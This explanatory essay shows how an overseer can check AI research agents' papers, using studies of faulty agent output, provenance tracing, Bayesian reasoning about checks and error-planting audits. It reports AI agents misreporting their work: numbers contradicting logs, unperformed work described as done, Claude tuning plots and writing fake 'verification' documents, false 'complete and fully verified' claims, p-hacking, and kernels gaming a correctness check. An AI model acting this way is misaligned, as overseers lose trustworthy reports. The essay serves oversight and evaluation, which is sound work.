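A = ¼ × [s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × [s(3, 4) + s(1, 2+3)]

where "2+3" is the pair you get by adding gluons 2 and 3 together. The first number must be positive for gluons 2, 3 and 4, and all four pairs must add up to zero. Take (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, 1) for gluons 2, 3 and 4. Gluon 1 is then (−3, −4). The four signs, in the order of the formula, are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so A = ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1.

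The physicists' own expression for four gluons is ½ × [s(2, 3) × s(4, 1) + s(1, 2) × s(3, 4)]. With the same numbers it gives ½ × [(−1) + (−1)], which is also −1.

Agreement for up to six gluons is weak evidence for the general formula, because the model extrapolated it from those cases. A better test would use larger cases: a short program could pick thousands of random sets of seven or more gluons, compute each amplitude with the recursion, and compare it with the formula. The answer is always −1, 0 or 1, so the comparison is exact, and one confirmed mismatch would show that the formula or the recursion was wrong.

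The non-physicist would still rely on specialists for the recursion. Guevara and colleagues derived a special version of it for momenta that line up. If that version contained a mistake, the formula could agree with it and still be wrong about gluons. A specialist also has to judge how much the result matters, since this alignment is impossible for real momenta in ordinary space-time and requires either complex numbers or a mathematical variant of space-time with two time dimensions.

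Later work has made a mistake less likely. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) recovered one of the expected contributions to the amplitude by a different calculation. *Gluons and Knots* (2026) found a new way to write the amplitude and gave a proof that Lean checked. That proof starts from physical assumptions, and a physicist still has to decide whether they describe gluons correctly.

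## Are the numbers being checked the ones the work produced?

Suppose a table in the sixty-page paper lists a score of 71.4% for the new method, using a quarter of the usual computing power. The score is physically possible and close to what the agent predicted. But if it came from a run that used half the usual power, the claim is false, and the overseer can't detect that with those checks. She also needs the score's provenance, the record of which run, dataset and calculation produced it.

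She already knows where the scores from her engineer's tests came from. But most of the numbers in the paper come from the agent's own runs, and she has time to repeat only a few of those runs.

### An average that 20 ratings cannot have

She can catch some false numbers from the paper alone. Suppose the agent had 20 people each give the new model's answers one whole-number rating from 1 to 5, and reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 = 69.4. A total of 69 would give an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 would give 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible. Researchers call this check the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

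An average that fails the test may still be real. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 19 ratings adding up to 66 would average 3.47, and the paper's only mistake would be the number of ratings. With 20 ratings, an invented average also has about a one in five chance of passing, because only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur. With 100 ratings or more, every average with two decimals is possible, so the test can't catch anything.

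A score copied from the wrong run would pass too, because it is a real score. Somebody has to compare the paper with the agent's files to catch this mistake.

### 135 papers from nine agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 135 papers by AI agents. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups, nearly all to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its answer fails. The scientists also set the conditions a successful paper had to meet.

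Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers, one on each direction. For each paper, they had the original paper, its code and data, Internet access, the full list of conditions and no time limit. Some conditions were about integrity; for example, the numbers in the paper had to match the agent's logs. Others were about whether the paper was complete and achieved what the scientist wanted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, with access to the code and logs.

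None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, the paper's numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one fault. Only two presented numbers typed into a program as if the program had computed them.

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence |
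|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

A paper failed on integrity if it missed a single condition. If meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each. The other six agents would still have passed on none.

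The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also the highest-scoring agent, which is a reason to check its grades against another model's. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same instructions and conditions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both graders found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by agents with openly available weights. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 papers this could be chance.

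Nobody has settled the disagreements by hand, so it isn't clear which grader was closer to the truth. The figure of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the choice of grader. But even the more lenient grader failed 18 of the 30 papers, so an overseer should expect mismatches between an agent's paper and its files to be common.

### "Complete and fully verified"

The agents had a chance to find these faults themselves. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, and had it assess its own work until it judged the paper complete. Lee and colleagues then reviewed the working records of 64 papers. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. The other six were all by GPT-5.6 Sol.

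In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished, and took the list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, even though four planned runs had never started.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce a benchmark result from the original paper before going further. It reproduced only an artificial example, confirmed that the document contained no placeholders or broken references, and declared the paper "complete and fully verified".

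An outsider who didn't understand the method could still have caught either mistake by comparing the finished work with the original plan or task. The agents had those documents too, but checked their work against something narrower. The overseer should therefore keep her own copy of the plan and have someone else list the runs that should exist.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

If a number in a paper contradicts the files, the agent may have invented it or copied a real result into the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to find out which is more common by tracing 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that weren't results. The researchers traced 158 of the other 211 to the right source and found no support for the remaining 53.

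Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 matched a value in the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. The other six had no source. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers had such a match.

For example, one paper reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files this was the comparison method's result. Another paper presented the result of a single run as the average of three. Human researchers make careless mistakes with numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a program that recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

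However, probably fewer than four in five of the numbers were misplaced results, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When the researchers added seven to the last digit of 1,351 reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 matched something in the files, which is about as many as would match by chance if the agents had invented all 53.

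Some of the matches are too specific to be coincidences. The 0.9992 was a measurement of the right kind from a closely related run, so the agent very probably picked up the wrong result. But one paper reported a ratio of 1.57, and the match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The study shows that agents sometimes report a real result in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that they do this more often than they invent numbers.

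Chance matches also make searching the files for each reported number an unreliable check. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, a search found a match for 87% of the unsupported numbers in one and 95% in the other. An agent's assurance that every number in its paper appears in its logs is therefore very weak evidence that the work produced those numbers.

### Matching a number to its run

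Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares what the numbers describe. For each number in the paper, it collects the surrounding words, or the row, column and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value and scores each one by how many words its label shares with the paper's description.

A number can still score well by chance if the files contain many similar results, so the program repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original only if its score is high enough and beats the score of every altered version.

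One paper reported that an entropy "rises" to 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the claim. Another paper reported a test result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a training setting, so the program didn't certify the result. The researchers who traced the numbers by hand, without seeing the program's results, reached the same conclusions in both cases.

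The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) came from the right source. Its rules were fixed before anyone labelled the numbers. It did about as well on papers set aside for a final test, where 27 of the 29 numbers it certified were right. But it certified only about 23% of all the results in that test, after adjustment for the sampling.

In the two samples, an estimated 57% and 72% of the numbers the program didn't certify had a proper source. The program often missed these because a sentence listed several results at once, or because another entry in the files had a more similar label. If it were used to reject claims, it would have a false-alarm rate of more than 60%. An overseer can treat a certificate as good evidence of where a number came from, but a missing certificate is only a reason to look further.

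The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. It recognised more of the properly sourced numbers than the program did (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the program's seven. Using both worked best. On claims that the researchers had not used to tune either method, 52 numbers passed both checks, and 51 of those were right. The overseer could accept numbers that pass both and have a person check the rest, starting with those that matter most to her decision.

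She should also check numbers other than the headline results. GPT-6 Astra had rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers nearly as honest as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. One possible reason is that the grading conditions covered only two or three numbers per paper. Opus 5.5 may have reported those correctly and the rest less carefully, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues haven't confirmed this.

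### A false plot that looked like the true one

An agent can also adjust a calculation until the result looks right. The number in the paper may then still match the files. In March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described this happening while he supervised Claude Opus 4.5.

The project was a calculation Schwartz was confident he could do himself. When electrons collide with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, physicists can describe the shape of the resulting spray of particles with a single number. The usual approximations fail near one value of that number, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there. He limited himself to giving Claude written instructions.

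With help from two other AI models, he and Claude drew up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude had finished seven of the 14 tasks in the first stage when it said it was ready for the second. Anyone with a copy of the plan could have caught this by counting the finished tasks. By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations.

When Schwartz read Claude's work closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of finding the errors that made them disagree. He later asked for a plot with an uncertainty band based on three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one source because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother. When he asked Claude to verify its formulas, it produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper.

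The final plot, which Schwartz confirmed after many cross-checks, looked much like the false one. An overseer who checked only whether the plots looked reasonable would have accepted both. An engineer who knew no particle physics might have compared the plotting program with Schwartz's instructions and noticed that one of the three sources was missing.

Such a comparison would not have exposed the worst error, which was in the paper's central formula. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and everything else followed from it. Schwartz missed the error at first, then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. A perfect record of how Claude produced each number would have led back to the same formula, which only a specialist would have recognised as wrong.

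The project eventually succeeded. Schwartz told Claude which standard tests to run, such as whether the new result agreed with a simpler approximation where both should hold. Each test took Claude only about five minutes and exposed mistakes, but Claude had been unable to choose the tests itself. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but he found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms.

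After two weeks, about 110 drafts and a check of every step, he had a paper with a new theorem that other physicists are using. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months without AI. That saving depended on a supervisor who could have done the calculation himself, and the overseer of the sixty-page paper lacks that expertise.

### Numbers that are wrong in every file

A wrong number can also pass a provenance check if the agent made the mistake before writing its logs. In one project in *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce nine known frequencies to within 5%. One frequency should have been 0.250, and the agent's simulation gave 0.234, an error of 6.4%. But the agent divided each error by the largest frequency, 0.983, instead of the one it was checking. This made the 6.4% error look like 1.6%, and the largest of the nine errors appeared to be 1.73%.

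The agent later compared the 1.73% in its paper with the 1.73% in its log and wrote, "Everything verifies." The number had come from the run that the paper described, but the calculation was wrong. An overseer could have found the mistake with a calculator if she had asked for the two lists of frequencies as well as the reported error.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted errors in 74 small sets of scientific results, each with a program, a log, a results file and a report. In 49 sets, the errors made the files or the report disagree. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the report. An automated check that compared each reported number with its stated source caught all 49 inconsistent sets and none of the 25 consistent ones.

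An AI model from a different company than the one that wrote the code caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the code should have given 1, but the reported number was 1,000. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that Dong had left unaltered. It was right about eight, where Dong had introduced small defects by accident, and wrong about four.

Running the programs again was the most direct check. It missed only four planted errors, where the right answer was so close to zero that the comparison treated the difference as negligible. These programs were small, so rerunning them took little compute. A training run may take days, but the overseer can often repeat the last part of the work with much less compute. For instance, if the agent saved the finished model, an engineer can score it again without retraining it.

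### Who should trace the numbers

The overseer should give this job to her engineer or another third party. An agent that checks its own work may repeat the mistake it is looking for, as Fable 5 did when it copied its list of runs from the faulty launch script. It may also leave out unfavourable runs, as the agents in InnovationEval did. The engineer should therefore get records such as the list of completed runs from the people who operate the computers.

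She can have the engineer trace only some of the numbers, starting with the ones her decision depends on. She can then pick others at random once the paper is final, so that the agent can't prepare only those. If one in ten of the paper's numbers were unsupported, ten random picks would have a 65% chance of including at least one, and 20 would have an 88% chance. For each number, the engineer should find the run, confirm that its settings match the paper's description, and recalculate the result from the saved output.

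The agent can make this check much easier by having a program copy each result from a labelled file into the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would prevent most of the misplaced numbers they found. Copying results this way would not prevent mistakes like the wrong percentage in Opus 4.8's log, so somebody still has to repeat part of the calculation.

If the overseer uses another AI agent as the auditor, she can test it by planting errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI research system with built-in auditing, used 50 claims from each of three AI systems. The researchers inflated 25 of each 50 and gave an auditing agent the records each system had kept. This kind of test gives the auditor's false-pass rate and a false-alarm rate, which is rough because some of the unaltered claims may also be wrong. She should read the auditor's rejections of those claims before counting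 them as false alarms.

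## How much confidence should a passed check give?

The sixty-page paper has passed the engineer's small-model test. With 30% of the usual computing power, the new method scored at least as well as the usual one. The overseer now has to judge how likely the saving is to hold in the full-size run. That depends on how likely the claim was to be true before the test and how often false claims pass such a test.

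Suppose about three in ten of the agent's earlier claims of this kind held up at full size, so she starts with 30% confidence in a new one. Suppose also that the test passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true, and 285 of those would pass. Of the 700 false claims, 140 would pass. So 285 of the 425 claims that pass, or 67%, would be true. Of the 575 that fail, only 15, or about 3%, would be true.

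### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. The probability that a claim is true and passes is P(true) × P(pass | true), where the bar means "given that". The probability that it is false and passes is P(false) × P(pass | false). Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in odds form:

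P(true | pass) / P(false | pass) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the check. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable a pass is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The posterior odds are 0.43 × 4.75, or about 2.04, so the probability that the claim is true is 2.04/(1 + 2.04), or 67%.

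For a failure, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. The odds drop to 0.027, which is a probability of about 3%.

This form separates the quality of the test from what anyone believed beforehand. A colleague who gave the claim a 10% chance should move to 35% after the pass, and one who gave it 50% should move to 83%. They can agree that the test multiplied the odds by 4.75 even though they still disagree about how likely the claim is.

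If the false-pass rate is 80% instead of 20%, the ratio for a pass drops to about 1.19, and the overseer's belief rises only from 30% to 34%. A failure would also be weaker evidence than before and would lower her belief to 10%.

With the original rates, a pass multiplied the odds by 4.75 and a failure divided them by 16, so the failure was the stronger evidence. If both error rates are below 50%, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass whenever the false-pass rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. Physical bounds are an extreme case, since a failure is close to decisive but a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.05 if 95% of false claims are physically possible. With the number-tracing program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure because the program's false-alarm rate is so high.

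### Retries

If a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each time and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the claim passes at least once 89% of the time. A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once. If the agent reports only that the claim passed, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.89, or 1.12, and the overseer should raise their probability that the claim is true from 30% to 32%.

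If she saw the full record of one pass and nine failures, she should instead be practically certain that the claim is false, because a true claim would fail nine of ten checks less than once in a billion times.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how much this kind of search raises the false-pass rate in data analysis. They gave four AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". When there is no effect, 5% of results pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

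Suppose, generously, that an agent always detects a real effect. At the nominal false-positive rate of 5%, a significant result would then raise the overseer's belief that the effect is real from 30% to 90%. At a rate of 54% it would raise that belief only to 44%, and at 98% it would leave it at 30%. Some agents applied the textbook remedy of adjusting their results for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because they had seen the data before deciding which analyses to try.

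Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction that an engineer can apply without knowing how the agent searches. She resets the agent and runs it again, with the same instructions, on many smaller random samples of the data. The agent's original analysis is a piece of code, so she can run that code on every sample too. She separates the favourable samples, where the code gives a p-value at least as low as the one the agent reported, from the rest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.) Then she counts how often the agent picks the same analysis again in each group:

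corrected p = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here a is the share of favourable samples on which the agent picks the analysis again, and b is the same share for the other samples. If the agent reported p = 0.03 and the shares are 60% and 20%, the corrected value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the two shares are equal, the results did not influence the choice and the p-value stays at 0.03. The formula is Bayes' rule again, and it gives the probability that the data look favourable given that the agent chose this analysis.

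In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5%. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, an agent running on GPT-6-Luna openly tried to limit its own search, but it still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The method requires the agent to return to the same analysis reasonably often, and an agent told to "find me something interesting" may choose a different one every time.

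People can add retries of their own. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that analyse tests comparing two versions of a product. Experimenters hoped for positive results, and in several sessions the agent suggested dropping the readings from unfavourable days.

A trap can reveal whether an agent chooses its results after looking at the test scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) sets this trap with five candidate methods whose rankings are reversed on the final test, so the one with the best training and validation scores has the worst test score. An honest agent will pick that candidate and report its poor test score, so an agent that reports the candidate with the best test score has probably used the test scores to choose it.

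Agents don't always search for flattering results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which researchers read all the code the agents had committed and the raw record of their calls to the language model. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to establish that the false-pass rate is low, but they suggest that it depends heavily on what people ask for, so an overseer who asks for "a compelling finding" is likely to get one.

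### Checks that share a flaw

Three passes are much more convincing than one if the checks are independent. Each pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4.75, so three passes multiply them by about 107, and the overseer's belief rises from 30% to 98%. But suppose all three checks use the same small models and the same questions, so that any claim that passes one will pass the others. Then the second and third passes add no evidence, and her belief should stay at 67%, where it was after the first pass.

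Most sets of checks fall between these extremes. Suppose five in six of the agent's false claims rest on a lucky run, and only 5% of those pass a fresh test on small models. In the remaining sixth, the saving is real but exists only in small models, and 95% of those claims pass. The average false-pass rate is still 20%. After three fresh tests on small models, nearly all the claims based on lucky runs have failed at least one, but most of the claims that hold only in small models have passed all three. Her belief after three passes should be 72%, far short of 98%. She would do better to spend the money on one test with a larger model.

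In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best of the eleven ranked systems, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Running the same model again found nothing new, but pooling the findings of all the systems raised the total to 93, so different systems missed partly different errors.

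Combining the eleven systems helped less than it would have if they had missed errors independently. In that case, multiplying their miss rates gives a chance of about one in 6,500 that all of them would miss a given error, so together they should have found all 100, but they missed seven. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. From one paper, for example, he removed the details of pre-registration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission.

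### Training against the check

An agent that learns from its results can make false claims that pass a check more often than luck alone would allow. Suppose it develops its methods in thousands of small-model runs and keeps whatever scores best in repeated trials. Repeating the trials filters out lucky runs, but not savings that exist only in small models. If these make up five in six of its false claims, the false-pass rate of the overseer's test rises from 20% to 80%, even though the test hasn't changed, and a pass raises her confidence from 30% to only 34%. Sakana's search for fast kernels went wrong in a similar way, because it kept the highest-scoring programs and some of those had avoided the correctness check.

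An agent can also make a check uninformative by running it privately first and submitting only ideas that pass. Suppose it has 100 ideas, of which five work. It runs the small-model test on all of them, and about five good ideas and 19 bad ones pass. If it submits one of these at random, that idea has a 20% chance of working. If the overseer then repeats the test on the same models and questions, the idea is certain to pass again. If she treats this as new evidence, she will raise her estimate of the chance that the idea works from 20% to 54%, when it should stay at 20%.

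She therefore needs the false-pass rate among the claims the agent submits after any testing of its own. That rate may be far higher than the rate among its raw ideas. The two will be closer if the agent could not run or imitate the test beforehand.

### Meehl's risky predictions

Paul Meehl thought that tests in much of psychology had such high false-pass rates that passing them meant little. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he imagines a theory of the weather. Nobody will be impressed if the theory correctly predicts that it will rain at some point in April. But if it correctly predicts which seven days in April will have rain, people should start to take it seriously. There are about two million ways to choose seven days out of 30, so a guess would almost never be right.

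Meehl remarks that Bayesians agree on this point with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by exposing theories to refutation. Bayesians put it in terms of expectedness, the overall probability of the observed result whether or not the theory is true. In the overseer's test, the expectedness of a pass is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 42.5%, so a pass is not very surprising. If only 1% of false claims passed, the expectedness would be 29%, nearly all of it from true claims, and a pass would raise her belief to 98%.

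Popper and the Bayesians disagree about theories that seem improbable at the start. Popper welcomed such bold theories because they rule out more, but a Bayesian needs stronger evidence to believe them.

Many predictions are only that one number will be larger than another. Meehl (1967) argued that, with a precise enough experiment, such a prediction comes true about half the time even if the theory is worthless, because two groups are almost never exactly equal. A correct prediction can then at most double the odds that the theory is right, which would raise an overseer's confidence in it from 30% to 46%. The signed predictions that Eulig drew from agents' explanations were of this kind, so they were more useful for exposing wrong explanations than for supporting right ones.

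Predicting only that two groups will differ is weaker still. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of a 1990 paper by Meehl, men and women in a sample of thousands differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire. A theory that predicted "a difference" on an item picked at random would have passed 92% of the time.

In the 1990 paper, Meehl proposed an index that rewards a theory both for coming close and for ruling a lot out. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives the formulas:

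closeness = 1 − (size of the miss / plausible range)

intolerance = 1 − (width of the prediction / plausible range)

index = closeness × intolerance

The plausible range, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*, covers the results people would have considered possible without the theory. Suppose a new training method could plausibly change a test score by anything from −10 to +10 points, a range of 20. One agent predicts only that the score will rise. This prediction allows half the range, so its intolerance is 0.5, and any increase gives it an index of 0.5. Another agent predicts a rise of 3 to 4 points, and the score rises by 5. This prediction misses by one point, so its closeness is 0.95. Its intolerance is also 0.95, which gives it an index of 0.90, much higher than the vaguer prediction gets for being correct.

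A Bayesian calculation that uses the measured number instead of "pass" or "fail" can give a similar result. If the second agent's theory implies that measurements typically land about a point from 3.5, a result of 5 is roughly 2.6 times as probable under the theory as it would be if every value in the range were equally likely. That is slightly stronger evidence than the factor of 2 for correctly guessing the direction.

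The index can mislead readers who mistake it for a probability. If the second agent's result had been −5, its index would still have been 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, higher than that of the agent that correctly predicted an increase. An agent that named a single number at random would average about 0.67. *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences* (Hogarty, 2000) found in simulations that the precision of a prediction affects the index far more than its accuracy does. An agent scored on the index could therefore raise its score by making its predictions narrower without making them more accurate.

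The index also differs from Bayes' rule in how it treats repeated successes. Meehl averaged it over experiments and reported the number of experiments alongside, so ten correct guesses about direction still average 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, ten independent successes that each double the odds multiply them by 1,024. Meehl described the index as rough and tentative in *Appraising and Amending Theories*. It is more useful as a reminder to ask what a prediction rules out than for deciding which claims to believe.

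Meehl also explains why a failed prediction may not refute a theory. The prediction depends on assumptions about the instruments and the experimental conditions as well as on the theory, and any of these may be wrong. Errors in the set-up raise the overseer's false-alarm rate. If her engineer sometimes sets up the runs wrongly, so that 20% of true claims fail instead of 5%, a failure lowers her belief in the claim to 10% instead of 3%. A precise success is less open to this doubt, because an error in the theory and an unrelated error in the set-up would have to cancel almost exactly.

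### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher Deborah Mayo shares the same concern about easy tests but does not assign probabilities to theories. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would have had a high probability of doing worse on the test if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. For a simple pass or fail, severity is one minus the false-pass rate. The overseer's test therefore has a severity of 80%, which ten hidden retries would reduce to 11%.

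Severity also depends on how strong the claim is. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) discuss Mayo's example of a water plant whose leaking cooling system may be releasing overheated water. The normal temperature is 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a typical error of one degree. The claim "above 150" has passed a severe test, because the average would have been below 152 more than 97% of the time if the true temperature were 150 or lower. The claim "above 153" has not passed a severe test, because the average would have been 152 or lower only 16% of the time if the true temperature were 153.

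If a new method beats the old one by two points, and the typical error in that difference is one point, the result is good evidence of some improvement but poor evidence of a three-point improvement. An agent summarizing the result can easily claim the larger improvement anyway.

Mayo and the Bayesians have argued for decades about whether retries matter. Under the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept, the evidence in a set of results depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those results. It then doesn't matter whether a researcher planned to stop after 100 patients or kept going until the result looked good. Mayo objects that a researcher who may stop at any time is certain to reach a "significant" result eventually, even if the effect does not exist.

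Mayo's other example is a drug trial that finds no benefit. The researcher then searches through age groups, occupations and medical histories until some subgroup has done better on the drug. The likelihood ratio for a benefit in that subgroup is the same whether the researcher chose it before or after looking at the data. Mayo thinks the problem is the search, which would probably have found such a subgroup even if the drug did nothing. A Bayesian could answer that the subgroup deserves a low prior, but Mayo thinks the hypothesis may be perfectly believable.

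Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the ratio does not account for how the researcher ran the test. But they argue that severity still matters when planning a test, because a test of precise, conflicting predictions can be expected to produce a more decisive ratio.

Much of this dispute disappears for the overseer, because she sees only an agent's report that a claim passed, not the raw data. The probability of getting that report when the claim is false depends on how many attempts the agent made and which of them it mentions. After ten hidden retries, that probability is 89% instead of 20%, so a Bayesian who takes the retries into account will agree with Mayo that the pass is nearly worthless.

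They still disagree about the prior. Suppose two claims pass the same test, one with a prior probability of 30% and the other with a prior of 1%. A Bayesian would now give the first a probability of 67% and the second 5%. Mayo holds that the test probed both equally well, and that how well a claim has been probed is separate from how probable it is. She allows priors only when the quantity in question varies and has a known frequency distribution.

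The overseer needs a probability to decide whether to spend money on a training run. If she considered only the check's severity, she would treat a modest claimed saving and an implausibly large one alike. Her 30% prior has some basis in frequency because it comes from the record of the agent's earlier claims. A new kind of claim has no such record, so a precise prior would be little more than a guess. In that case, she can report the two error rates and show how the conclusion changes with the prior.

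Each side also accuses the other of neglecting alternatives. Van Dongen and colleagues use the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the only alternative is that all swans are black, a single white swan is enough to decide between them. Mayo replies that the white swan has hardly tested the claim, because it could also have come from a population with 30% white swans. The false-pass rate is zero under the first alternative and 30% under the second. The overseer's false-pass rate also depends on the alternative, and the 20% figure is a weighted average of 5% for lucky runs and 95% for savings that exist only in small models.

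### Planting errors to measure the false-pass rate

All these calculations require a false-pass rate. An outsider who cannot follow the research can still estimate it by running the check on claims she knows to be false and measuring what fraction pass.

Suppose the engineer's company has records of 20 training methods that looked promising but saved nothing at full size. She puts each one through the small-model test, and four pass, which suggests a false-pass rate of 20%. With only 20 methods, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so a pass could justify confidence of anywhere from 88% down to 48%. If 20 out of 100 methods passed, the plausible range for the rate would narrow to 13% to 29%, and the range for confidence to 76% down to 58%.

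If there are no old failures to use, someone can plant errors in sound work. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made equal numbers of subtle, clear and blatant errors wherever they could. They gave the twelve AI reviewers they tested an unaltered copy of each paper to measure the false-alarm rate, which was below 10% for most systems.

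The results show why she needs to test the exact check she plans to use. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 71% overall, but it found 80% of the numerical errors and only 47% of the places where a paper misrepresented a source it cited. Most systems also found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so planting more blatant errors would have raised their scores.

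A checker's false-alarm rate has to be measured separately from the share of errors it catches. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors in Litvak's test, but it made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. If a paper passed only when the reviewer had no complaints, hardly any paper would pass, whether or not it was correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both rates for an AI checker of published papers. The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had helped to write. They also had people check whether 316 mistakes that the AI had flagged in 60 other papers were real.

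### Where the estimate breaks down

Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. He had to make the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, before the test could distinguish between the systems. The measured false-pass rate therefore depended on how subtle he made the errors. He points out that his errors may not resemble those in real papers, and that even if they do, the most common errors in real papers may be the ones AI reviewers miss.

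He suggests estimating the real mix of errors from those that reviewers find. If a system catches 10% of planted errors of some type and finds three of that type in real papers, there are probably about 30. But if it catches no planted errors of a type, it will find none in real papers either, and their number can't be estimated this way. This would have happened with his seven omissions if they had been a separate type.

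A planted error also tends to stand out because the rest of the paper is still correct. If someone changes a number in a table, the new number may contradict the text. An agent that makes a mistake early on may carry it through the whole paper without any contradiction. Dong's automated check missed errors that were consistent in this way.

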